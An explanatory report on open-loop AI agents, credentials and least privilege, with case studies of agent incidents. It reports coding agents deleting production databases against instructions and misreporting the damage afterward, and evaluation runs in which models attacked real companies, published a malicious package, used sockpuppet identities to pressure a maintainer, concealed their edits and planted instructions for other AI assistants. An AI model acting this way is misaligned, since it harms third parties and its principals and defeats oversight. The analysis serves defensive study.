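# Security risks of AI agents that act without feedback, and how agents are identified and given access

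## What open-loop agents are, and how software proves who it is

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output can query a database, create a server in a cloud account or buy something on a website. To do these things, an agent needs credentials, such as a password or a key, that prove its identity or its right to use a system. An agent acts in an open loop when no feedback can correct or stop its action before the effects spread. A mistake, a hostile instruction or a stolen key can then do as much damage as the credentials permit. Securing agents therefore draws on two older fields, control engineering and the management of identity and access.

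Definitions of "agent" vary. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describe systems that decide and act "with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals". Nichols, Nevo and Greaves (2025), in *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem*, doubt that a single technical definition can work. A definition based on planning, memory and action would also cover a program that learns to play Atari games, which poses quite different risks. They settle for a compound system that includes at least one language model. An agent's tools matter most for security, because a model without tools can only produce text that somebody else must act on.

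### From text to action

Suppose an employee tells a travel-booking agent, "Book my trip to the March conference." The agent can reach her mailbox, her calendar and the company's account with a travel agency, but the model inside it has no direct access to any of these. The model receives text, including her instruction and a list of available tools, and produces text. Some of that output is tool calls, each giving the name of a tool and the values to use. One call might search her mailbox for the name of the conference. Ordinary software around the model, usually called the harness, reads the call, attaches a credential that the mail service accepts and sends the request. It then adds the answer to the model's input, and the model proposes another call. Many harnesses connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard.

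*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes retrieval tools, which collect information, from execution tools, which change something. The travel agent uses a retrieval tool to search the mailbox and an execution tool to buy the ticket. The paper also separates planning the steps from carrying them out, though in simple agents one model does both. In traditional software, a developer largely fixes the sequence of steps in advance. The travel agent's model chooses each step based on the task and what it has read so far, so nobody can list its requests beforehand.

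Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that a model alone is open-loop, because its input includes only the part of the situation that the harness copies in, and nothing carries over between steps unless the harness copies it in again. They conclude that recovery from errors is a property of the harness and does not improve with a better model. That is probably too strong, since a better model should also make better use of error messages. But no model can act on a fact that neither the harness nor a tool has fetched.

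### Open and closed loops

A heater on a timer is open-loop, and a heater with a thermostat is closed-loop. The terms have a stricter meaning in planning research. *FICO* (2025), a paper on routing many moving agents through a shared space, defines an open-loop controller as one that uses the state of the world only at time zero. A closed-loop controller can use the state at every step. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to language models. An open-loop agent chooses action aₜ at step t with probability π(aₜ | o₀), where o₀ is its first observation. A closed-loop agent uses π(aₜ | hₜ), where hₜ is the history of everything it has seen and done up to step t. The paper's examples of open-loop agents include HuggingGPT, an early system that planned a whole sequence of tasks from the user's request and did not revise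 the plan while the tasks ran.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calculates the difference in a simple example. An agent moves twice, each time up or down. Going down first earns 20 whatever the second move is. Going up first leads to one of two places with equal probability. In one, moving up again earns 30 and moving down earns nothing, while in the other the rewards are reversed. If the agent must choose both moves in advance, going up first earns 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0 = 15 on average, so its best plan is to go down and take 20. An agent that can see where it is after the first move should go up, because it can then choose the second move that earns 30.

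The gap of 10 exists only because the first move has an uncertain outcome. Where each action has one predictable result, a fixed plan does as well as one that adapts, and it takes few resources to run. A fixed plan can also protect against prompt injection (text planted to make an agent follow an outsider's instructions), because text the agent reads partway through cannot rewrite a plan made before it started reading. A defence called CaMeL is based on this idea.

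Some agents fall between open-loop and closed-loop. A planner that makes a new plan at every step and executes only the first move becomes closed-loop, as *FICO* notes, but this usually takes a lot of computation. The agent in *AdaPlanner* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) instead checked its progress at chosen points. In a simulated household, its plan for putting a clean lettuce on the table ended each part with a test, such as whether the agent now held the lettuce. If the test failed, the model rewrote the plan and resumed from the point of failure. Between tests, the agent relied on its existing plan.

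Most agents now in use are closed-loop in the planning sense, since the harness returns each tool result to the model. A tool result, however, is one narrow view of a system that the agent mostly cannot see. Li and colleagues give the case of web agents that observe only the open tab, or the part of a page that fits the screen. An agent can read every result and still lack feedback on

- whether the action had its intended effect,
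- whether the target is what the agent takes it to be,
- whether the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts, approves.

This division is a working definition, chosen for comparing incidents in this report. Planning researchers do not make this distinction, and an agent that meets Li and colleagues' definition of closed-loop may lack all three.

The travel agent can run into each of these gaps. If the connection drops after it orders a ticket but before it receives confirmation, trying again may buy a second ticket. It may find an email about the right conference that refers to last year's meeting. Or the employee's manager may cancel the trip by telephone while the purchase waits in a queue. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes similar problems for an assistant that sends out a reviewed report. A failed acknowledgement can leave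 delivery uncertain, a contact can change, or somebody can withdraw an approval after the message has entered the queue.

Feedback must also arrive early enough. Zhang and colleagues use the term "control lag" for the number of steps between the harness detecting a problem and a correction reaching the model. During those steps, the model keeps acting on false information. If an action cannot be undone, no lag is tolerable, so the check has to come before the action.

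### How errors add up

Long runs make this pressing, as simple arithmetic shows. Suppose that each action goes wrong with a chance of 0.1%, independently of the others. A run of 1,000 actions is free of error with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, about 37%, so the chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If someone inspects the work after every ten actions and repairs whatever is wrong, the 63% does not change, because the inspection comes after the error. But at most nine more actions follow an error before the inspection, and four or five on average, compared with an average of about 500 when the only inspection is at the end. This helps with errors that do their damage gradually, such as a wrong date that spreads from the ticket to the hotel booking and the calendar, but not when a single wrong action deletes the calendar.

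An agent's ability to recover from errors can matter more than its error rate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) starts from the same formula and adds recovery. Under the formula, at 99% accuracy per step, the chance of a flawless run drops below one half at 69 steps. In the paper's model, an error at any step may contaminate a clean run, and a contaminated run may recover or fail outright. How long a run survives depends mainly on the rate at which the agent detects and recovers from errors.

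This result depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. If each action still has a 0.1% chance of error but the errors can depend on one another, the probability of at least one error in 1,000 actions can be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%. It is 0.1% if one run in a thousand goes wrong at every step and the others never do, and 100% if every run contains exactly one error.

Tests on actual agents disagree about where in this range they fall. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) finds that reliability declines more than proportionally as tasks get longer, infers that errors are positively correlated, and concludes that this makes long tasks exponentially worse. That conclusion needs a further assumption, because if the average error rate is held fixed, positive correlation concentrates errors in fewer runs and more runs finish without any. If an early error instead raises the rate of later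 ones, the chance of a first error stays the same, but more errors follow it. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports what looks like this second pattern, with average accuracy per step falling from 0.58 in the first third of a long run to 0.44 in the last, and agents rarely recovering after an error.

Other measurements suggest that the effect is not strong. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) found a small positive correlation in only one of four conditions. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which strings together up to 20 dependent tasks on software services, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed single tasks 94.9% of the time. If failures were independent, it would be expected to pass about 35% of the full chains, but it passed 72.7%. Part of the difference comes from the grading, which checks only the final task and the earlier results that later ones depend on, so some mistakes don't count.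 The 63% is best treated as a baseline that shows how a tiny error rate adds up over a thousand actions, not as a forecast for a particular agent.

### Identity and access

How far an error reaches depends on what other systems let the agent do. When the harness sends a request to the mail service, the service has to handle authentication (establishing who is asking) and authorization (deciding whether that party may do what it asks). In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, South (2025) observes that authentication has two parts when an agent acts for a user. The service should verify the agent's software, as well as the employee and her decision to let the agent act.

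The quickest arrangement is to skip this and have the employee give the agent her password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two of the concept paper's authors, says this has quickly become common. The agent can then do whatever she can do with that password, and the mail service cannot distinguish the agent from the employee.

OAuth, the common standard, lets software into an account without the password. The mail service asks the employee to log in on its own page and shows her what the agent's software would be allowed to do. If she agrees, the service issues a token, a string of characters that the software attaches to its requests. Often this is a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it, like a cinema ticket. Tokens that expire quickly limit the harm from theft. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues for swapping one token for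 another, gives an example that expires after one minute. NIST describes a less careful practice, in which developers give agents long-lived keys and often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs.

A token also has a scope, the set of actions and resources that it permits. One scope for Gmail, Google's mail service, allows software to read messages and settings, another only to send mail, and the widest to read, write, send and permanently delete everything. Google advises developers to choose the narrowest scope that meets their needs. The travel agent would need the scope for reading, and perhaps the one for sending. Gmail has no scope limited to "messages about this trip" or "mail to the travel agency only", so an agent that can read the invitation can also read the employee's salary letters. Security engineers call everything that can be harmed through one identity its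 blast radius, and this agent's blast radius is far larger than its task requires.

The principle of least privilege is to give an identity only the access that its present task needs. This is hard to apply to an agent because the access it needs becomes clear only as it works. The dates may turn out to be in a shared document instead of the mailbox, and the only suitable flight may cost more than usual. Booth and colleagues asked the public how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions, and Zhou and Zhang also count the incomplete plan among the basic difficulties of the field. South describes an approach in which the user approves an intention in plain language and the system translates it into a bundle of narrow permissions. But the translation can go wrong, especially if a language model does it.

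Zhou and Zhang's vocabulary helps distinguish the layers. The employee has a certain authority, such as the authority to spend the department's travel money. Her instruction is a grant, which passes part of that authority to the agent for this trip and within company policy. A fare above some limit may need an approval, which is an explicit confirmation from her or a designated reviewer. The agent's access to the purchase tool does not determine what authority the employee has, what she has granted, or whether a purchase needs approval.

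Jones and colleagues distinguish between impersonation and delegation, which differ in whose name the agent appears under. Under impersonation, the service that receives the token cannot tell the agent from the employee within the rights the token carries. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token can name both the employee whose rights are being used and the agent using them. If the agent buys the wrong ticket under impersonation, the travel agency's log shows that the employee bought it. Under delegation, the log can record that the agent bought it on her behalf, so the company can look for the fault in the right place and withdraw the agent's access without locking her out.

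Companies have long kept separate accounts for people and programs, and the travel agent fits neither kind. An employee's account is meant for someone who is present. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that OAuth and related protocols have built-in assumptions about human users that agents break by design, since an agent may act long after its user last opened a session, when there is no browser window left for asking her anything. South adds that a button click is a clear and auditable sign of what a user wants. An agent, by contrast, may have to infer its instructions from a forwarded chain of emails.

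For programs, companies use service accounts, with permissions that a developer sets once. This is tolerable when a program makes the same few requests every night. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that such accounts usually come with long-lived credentials embedded in configuration and standing permissions that nobody reviews. An agent gets the same credentials and permissions, but it chooses its actions from inputs the developer never saw and may hand parts of the work to other agents. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) similarly concludes that access rules that assume a predefined set of states are impractical for agents.

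Not everyone thinks agents need a new kind of machinery. South sees an agent calling an outside service as essentially an ordinary client application. South says existing OAuth methods work well while the agent stays inside one organisation and its user is present, but problems start when it crosses between organisations or acts later on its own. NIST likewise regards shared passwords and overly broad access as decades-old problems. Most of the components the travel agent needs do seem to exist already, and the open question is how to combine them.

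*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sketches one way to combine identity with delegation. The agent receives a workload identity, which is issued to a running program, with credentials that last for minutes. It also holds a delegation that specifies the employee, the task, the permitted tools, a budget and an expiry date. Any authority it passes to another agent must be a subset of its own. These limits would leave a thief who copied the token with little to gain. They would not stop the agent from booking the wrong week, because that purchase is within its scope, though the budget would cap the cost of the mistake.

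## Coding agents that deleted production data

An agent can do serious harm without exceeding the access its credentials allow. In 2025 and 2026, coding agents, which write and run software for developers, deleted live data at several companies with no attacker involved. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, gathered 253 public reports of agent incidents and checked them against the most detailed source available. Of the 72 in which an agent's own choice did harm outside a test, 62 had no attacker, and the most common harm was data loss. These counts cover only incidents that people chose to write about, so they are weak evidence of how often agents fail.

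### Replit, July 2025

Replit provides an agent that builds apps, and hosts the apps too. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, spent nine days directing the agent to build a front end for a database of business contacts, according to a Fast Company report quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. He then declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without explicit permission. When he came back, the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies were gone, Tom's Hardware reported. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a 20 July post, reproduced by NDTV, that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, the one the live app used.

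Until then, Replit apps had used a single database for development and live customer data, as the company acknowledged in a later announcement listed by PulseAugur. The agent could therefore erase the records with the same access it used to build the app, without looking for another credential. The freeze was an instruction to the model, and the database did not enforce it. The obstacle the agent had met and the command it ran are less certain, because those details come largely from the agent's own account.

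The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin said in his next post, reproduced by LatestLY, that the rollback had worked after all. The Stack noted that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. Reports differ on whether Lemkin or Replit restored the data.

Fortune (2025) reported that Masad announced separate development and production databases and a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to Replit's documentation, the agent now cannot modify the production database directly and reads it through a read-only copy. But if the agent removes a column from the development database, publishing the app removes it from production too, though Replit first flags changes that could lose data and waits for the user's approval.

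### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. Its case is the best documented of the three because both PocketOS and its cloud provider published accounts. PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote the company's account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

On Friday 24 April, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system kept for tests. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database, at the cloud provider Railway. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it worked for everything in the company's account. The agent sent a single request to delete the volume, which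 held the production database. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the token, the request and the result. Railway's API accepted the request because it came with a valid bearer token, just as it would have for a developer's script. The API deleted the volume immediately, whereas a user who deleted it on Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind.

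Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the scope of Railway's tokens. Crane writes that every token has unlimited power. Abdelwahab writes that a token can cover a whole account, one workspace or one project, and that a project token can be limited to a single environment. He says PocketOS's token was the broadest kind, but concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens made this easy to miss. Railway did offer narrower tokens, but the ones he lists restrict only where a token works, and none is for web domains only.

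Crane and Abdelwahab also give conflicting accounts of the backups. Crane found that Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself, and he restored the service from a three-month-old copy. Abdelwahab says that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, that Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of disaster, and that the company recovered all of the data. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. But the recovery came late for the rental firms, which had customers arriving on Saturday morning and no record of their bookings. Crane spent that day helping them reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

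Crane's post became famous for the agent's "confession" that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. The confession fits the facts, but it is weak evidence of what happened inside the model, which wrote it afterwards in answer to an accusing question. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions. Railway confirmed the request and the token, so the evidence for those does not depend on the agent's account.

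### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

Much less is publicly known about the Kiro case. Amazon confirms that in December 2025 there was a disruption to Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending on its cloud service AWS, in one of 39 regions. It blames a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on). According to The Decoder, Amazon also acknowledged to reporters that AI tools were involved, but called this "a coincidence".

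The rest comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times. According to Reuters' summary of the report, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes, it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon's statement does not confirm the decision or the duration. The newspaper also reported a second outage affecting AWS. Amazon calls that claim entirely false, and no named source supports it.

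One of the Financial Times's sources said the engineers let the agent, Kiro, resolve an issue "without intervention", according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Kiro used an engineer's role with "broader permissions than expected", as Amazon put it in the Financial Times report, *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*. Amazon added that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. Apparently no second person checked the work, since Amazon has now made peer review mandatory for access to production. The Stack noted that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers an agent's access. Amazon did not explain in its statement what the original issue was or how the team restored the service.

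### The model's judgement or the access settings

Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand. It has a commercial reason to say this because it sells Kiro, but it is right that this was possible. The same is true of the other two cases, since a person with the same access could have wiped Lemkin's records or PocketOS's volume. All three companies responded by changing what a request could do or who had to review it, and those changes would also restrain a careless employee.

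But a person with the same access probably would not have deleted the data. A developer who hits a credential mismatch in a test system is more likely to ask a colleague than to search unrelated files for a key and delete a disk. Lemkin's agent acted despite clear orders to change nothing. In the Kiro case, the broad role explains how the tool could delete an environment, if it did, but not why it would choose deletion as a fix. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) also found poor judgement of this sort in tests, where coding agents tend to act before reading what their action depends on, for example deleting the wrong file without checking which other files used it.

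Wang and colleagues tried to test such explanations by experiment. They rebuilt incidents offline in two versions, one containing the hazard H that the report blamed and one without it, and ran current models in both. For a model M, the effect of the hazard on the harm h is

τ_M = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)],

where "do" means that the experimenters set the hazard themselves. In the Replit rebuild, the agent has to fix a broken search during a code freeze. The software's tests recreate a table in the database shared with the live app, so an agent that runs the tests to check its fix wipes 1,206 records. In the control version, the tests use a temporary database. The models wiped the records in about half of the runs with the hazard and in none of the 15 control runs.

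This shows that the shared database was enough to lead current models to cause harm during ordinary work. It does not show how much of the blame belongs to the database and how much to the models, because harm required both the hazard and a model that acted without stopping to ask. The experimenters designed the controls so that even a reckless agent could do no harm in them, so the second term is close to zero by design. A model that always stopped to ask would bring the first term to zero as well, even with the hazard still in place.

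Across 108 rebuilds, the five main models caused harm in 18% to 33% of runs where the hazard was present. Differences between rebuilds explained 75% of the variance in harm, while differences between models explained only 2%. This suggests that access matters more than the choice of model, though the 2% figure covers only five fairly similar models. Some older or weaker models caused harm in 23 rebuilds where all five had been safe. On a subset of 63 rebuilds, a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of runs, compared with 15% to 35% for the main five. The Kiro case doesn't support either explanation. Wang and colleagues never reproduced its cloud version, which they attribute to how little the reports reveal about the session before the deletion.

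On the rebuilds that a model failed most often, they also added a note after each tool output that named the hazard and its consequence, such as that the tests would drop the production database. Harm fell to 1 of 40 runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62% for the others, compared with 83% to 98% with a neutral note of the same length. So the agents often lacked feedback on whether the target was what they thought it was. But better information would not always have been enough. In 42 of 208 harmful runs, the agent showed bad judgement by repeatedly taking the harmful step, even with a warning directly before it.

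Repeating the user's rule helped much less, leaving harm at 67% to 80%. This seems to conflict with *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents harmless tasks and counted actions the user had not authorised. In one scenario, an agent asked to tidy a folder also deletes the only copy of the production credentials. Anthropic's Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was allowed to touch, but it did so in 17.1% of runs once the researchers removed that passage. The results probably differ because a list of permitted files is easy to apply, whereas "change nothing" does not obviously forbid running a test.

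Qu and colleagues also found that how often an agent oversteps depends heavily on the software around the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in one product and 27.7% in another, mainly depending on whether the product stopped to ask before continuing. Changing the model within a single product also changed the rate, by up to 15.9 percentage points.

The access settings were therefore a cause, as Amazon says, but Amazon is wrong to conclude that the AI was not. Access is still the better thing for a company to fix first, because a limit on a credential applies whichever model is running and however it reasons.

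### Three changes to the PocketOS case

Enough is known about the PocketOS case to test such limits one at a time. In each hypothetical, the agent makes the same decision and finds a token in the same place, and only one other detail changes.

| Change | What happens to the request | What PocketOS loses |
|---|---|---|
| The token works only in the test environment | Railway refuses it | Nothing in production |
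| Deletion takes effect after 48 hours | Railway accepts it and schedules the deletion | Perhaps some hours of service, but no data |
| Backups sit under a separate identity | Railway deletes the volume | Whatever was written since the last backup, and service until the restore is done |

Restricting the token to staging is the only one of the three changes that would have stopped the request, and the agent would also have learned from the refusal that the volume was not part of staging. But a staging token could not have managed the live site's domains, which is presumably what PocketOS needed a token for. The company would have needed a second token for production, and the agent might have found that one instead if it had been left in a file. As far as Abdelwahab's list shows, a token limited to PocketOS's production environment would still have permitted the deletion. Only a token limited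 to certain operations, such as managing domains, would have let PocketOS do its work without giving access to the database.

Delayed deletion can protect data even if someone chooses the wrong token, because the deletion can be undone until the delay ends. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have left nearly 48 hours to cancel the deletion. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced this change a week after the incident. The delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time and the token used for it cannot also shorten the delay. It also covers only the deletion of whole volumes, so an agent that logged in to the database and erased the rows would have faced no delay.

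A backup under a separate identity covers that case too, because the credential used to destroy the data does not give access to the copy. It prevents less than the other changes, since the database still goes down and recent records may be lost, but it protects against the widest range of mistakes. Railway kept a backup of this kind at another site and may have recovered the data from it, though Abdelwahab does not say so. Crane evidently did not know about it, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. A backup shortens an outage only if the customer knows about it and can restore from it without waiting for the provider.

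### How common excessive access is

Surveys suggest many companies give agents more access than they need, but the answers depend heavily on the question. In a survey by Teleport, which sells access-control software, 70% of respondents said their AI systems had more access than a human in the same role, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*. Cequence Security, another vendor, and the research firm Enterprise Management Associates surveyed 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Of these, 94% were confident their agents had no more access than they needed, SecurityBrief UK reported.

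The samples differ, but the wording probably matters more, because respondents who say an agent has more access than it needs are admitting a failing, while those who say it has more than a person would have are only describing it. The Cequence survey also gives reason to doubt its respondents' confidence. Only 33% said they gave agents least-privilege access, so at least 61% of the sample must have been confident without doing so.

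In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, only 8% of respondents said that agents never exceed their intended permissions. This appears to be the survey behind the Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), which Zenity, a seller of security software for agents, commissioned. Respondents may have taken "intended permissions" to mean either what an agent's credentials allow or what people meant it to do. PocketOS's agent, for example, did only what its token allowed, but that went far beyond what anyone had intended. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise*, apparently describing the Cequence survey, reports that 65% of organisations had seen an agent act outside its intended scope, and that 29% of those suffered a measurable impact. That is about 19% of the whole sample, or some 38 organisations.

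In Teleport's survey, 76% of organisations whose AI had excessive access reported incidents, against 17% of those with least-privilege controls. The access did not necessarily cause the difference. An organisation that has just had an incident is more likely to conclude that its agents had too much access, and one that uses agents heavily may have both more excessive access and more incidents. The figures also seem to include suspected incidents. If the group with excessive access is the same 70% of respondents, the two rates imply an overall rate of about 58%, which is close to the combined share of respondents who confirmed an incident (35%) or only suspected one (24%).

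Respondents may also not know the answers. In a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers described in Zorz's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026), 84% claimed to see how AI systems access their data, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of organizations cannot clearly tell AI agents from humans. These figures are decent evidence of what managers believe and which controls they say they have. Measuring how much unneeded access agents hold would require reading permissions from the systems themselves and comparing them with what the agents use. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls the evidence on prevalence sparse, but argues that this is no reason to leave a production system exposed.

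A count of incidents would also miss access that has not yet done any harm. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers on one team who had turned off approval prompts in environments that held production credentials, because the interruptions slowed them down. Two of their agents deleted tables from production databases. Both were temporary tables that the developers had just made and meant to rebuild, so nothing of value was lost, and the company recorded no security incident.

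## Claude test runs that attacked real companies

The agents at Replit and PocketOS destroyed data belonging to the people they worked for. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's Claude models broke into the systems of outside organisations during security tests that were meant to run in isolation. The Claude agents received feedback on every action, over runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours, and most of the runs continued even though many of the results indicated that the targets were real.

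### The test and the open network

The tests were capture-the-flag challenges, a standard hacking exercise. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to find a hidden piece of information, the flag. Developers run such tests before a release to learn what an attacker could do with the model, so they turn off the filters that normally block hacking. This is safe only if the test environment has no connection to real systems.

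Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, explains what went wrong. The company told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, and set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the environment. The machines in it could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company knew they had access.

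Anthropic began looking for such incidents only after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access and found three incidents across six runs. The two affected organisations it had managed to reach by then had not noticed the incidents.

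The review also missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic came across it in August, when it was collecting transcripts for an outside investigation and found more runs with internet access. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and, in an assessment published in September, reported finding no other case of similar severity.

### Opus 4.7 and a company with the wrong name

In one challenge, the fictional target had nearly the same name as a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 confused the two in four runs. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions on the fictional target without finding the flag. It then came across the real company's website, downloaded user records, read people's chat histories and deleted a user's account. The model wrote in its reasoning that the site and its users were real. It recognized this in all four runs but never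 stopped because of it.

The model's mistake was about permission. Anthropic later paused the transcript at various points and questioned the model. In 89% of cases it answered that the company was real, but in 75% it also answered that it had authorization, on the grounds that the site was reachable from the exercise network and had the right name. When asked who had granted the authorization, it answered every time that its actions were not permitted.

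Anthropic also restarted Opus 4.7 from saved points in the transcript, sometimes changing the evidence. With the evidence unchanged, the model acted against the real site in about 69% of replays. Adding a registration record showing that the business was years old made almost no difference, as expected if the model already took the site to be real. A notice on the company's system that access was forbidden cut the rate to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining activity was only reading. A forceful note in the user's turn cut the rate to zero. The model could evidently use feedback about permission, but it rarely looked for it. Its reasoning questioned who owned the site, or whether it had authorization, in only 1.5% of replays.

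### Mythos 5 and the malicious package

In another challenge, a setup guide for the fictional company's staff included a step to install a software package that did not exist on PyPI, Python's public package registry. Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the company's machines to install it.

The model soon wrote that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet", and that publishing to the real registry would be "NOT okay". But it then concluded again that it was in a simulation, because it did not recognise the authorities that had issued the security certificates it saw, which were genuine, and because it thought the clocks' correct date, in 2026, was staged.

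The model published the package more than 1,300 actions later. Fifteen real systems installed and ran it before PyPI took it down less than an hour later. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security vendors that install new packages in isolation to check them for malware. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials while checking the package, and the model used them to enter that vendor's live database. The model mistook the scanners for scripted actors in the exercise. It was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out.

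Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could read the evidence correctly. It showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the run, one at a time, and they judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly concluded that the systems were real in about 1% of its actions. In 72% it had described what it saw as part of the simulation, and in 27% it had not addressed whether the systems were real.

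Changing the model's stated view did not change its behaviour much either. In replays starting where it was about to commit to the package, it wrote that the target might be real about 11% of the time, and 88% of the time when given extra signs that it was on the real internet. It acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays, with or without those signs. Only a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, but it still searched for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of the replays with that line.

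### Two models that tried to stop

The third incident involved an unreleased research model. Partway through the test, the environment automatically shut down the target machine because 24 hours had passed. The model searched for the machine, reached the internet and ran tests to check whether what it saw was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. It then scanned about 9,000 targets and used well-known techniques to break into a company's web application. Much later, it recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and ended the attack.

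In July, Anthropic saw this as a hopeful sign, since the newest of the three models was the one that had stopped. Its later replays weaken that reading. Restarted just before it stopped, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every ten further actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance that it would stop within 100 actions would be

1 − 0.945¹⁰ ≈ 43%,

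and the attack would continue in the meantime. If the chances are strongly correlated, as Anthropic points out, the model might never stop at all.

Giving the model a way to quit made far more difference. Anthropic changed the instructions to offer a command for ending a broken task, and promised no penalty for using it. In every replay with these instructions, the model gave up within four turns of finding its target gone.

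The fourth incident, in January, shows what can happen when such a command doesn't work. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 cut off its own target by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. It correctly concluded from its feedback that the task had become impossible and tried to abort, but a fault in Anthropic's harness made the command fail. It tried seven more times during the run. In between, it got into a third party's machine, found a password in a file, gained administrator access and read one person's personal information. It considered the possibility that the machine was not part of the exercise in only 1% of its reasoning passages.

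### A test with intended internet access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem in late July. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

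In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, then opened accounts under several invented identities and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It also sent messages to real people and planted instructions for their AI coding assistants to read. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But it concluded that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases, and that vigilant people had prevented it where no technical barrier would reliably have done so.

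AISI discovered this on 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI stopped every run within an hour, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in this summer's incidents was that nobody was monitoring the tests. That is slightly unfair to AISI, whose general monitoring did flag the problem, but AISI accepts that it had nothing designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

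### Accounts that agents open for themselves

The agents in the deletion cases used credentials that someone had given them or left accessible. Mythos 5 also created its own credentials by signing up for public services. No principal grants these accounts or sets their scope, so least privilege can't be used to restrict them. The only limits are each service's own sign-up checks and rules.

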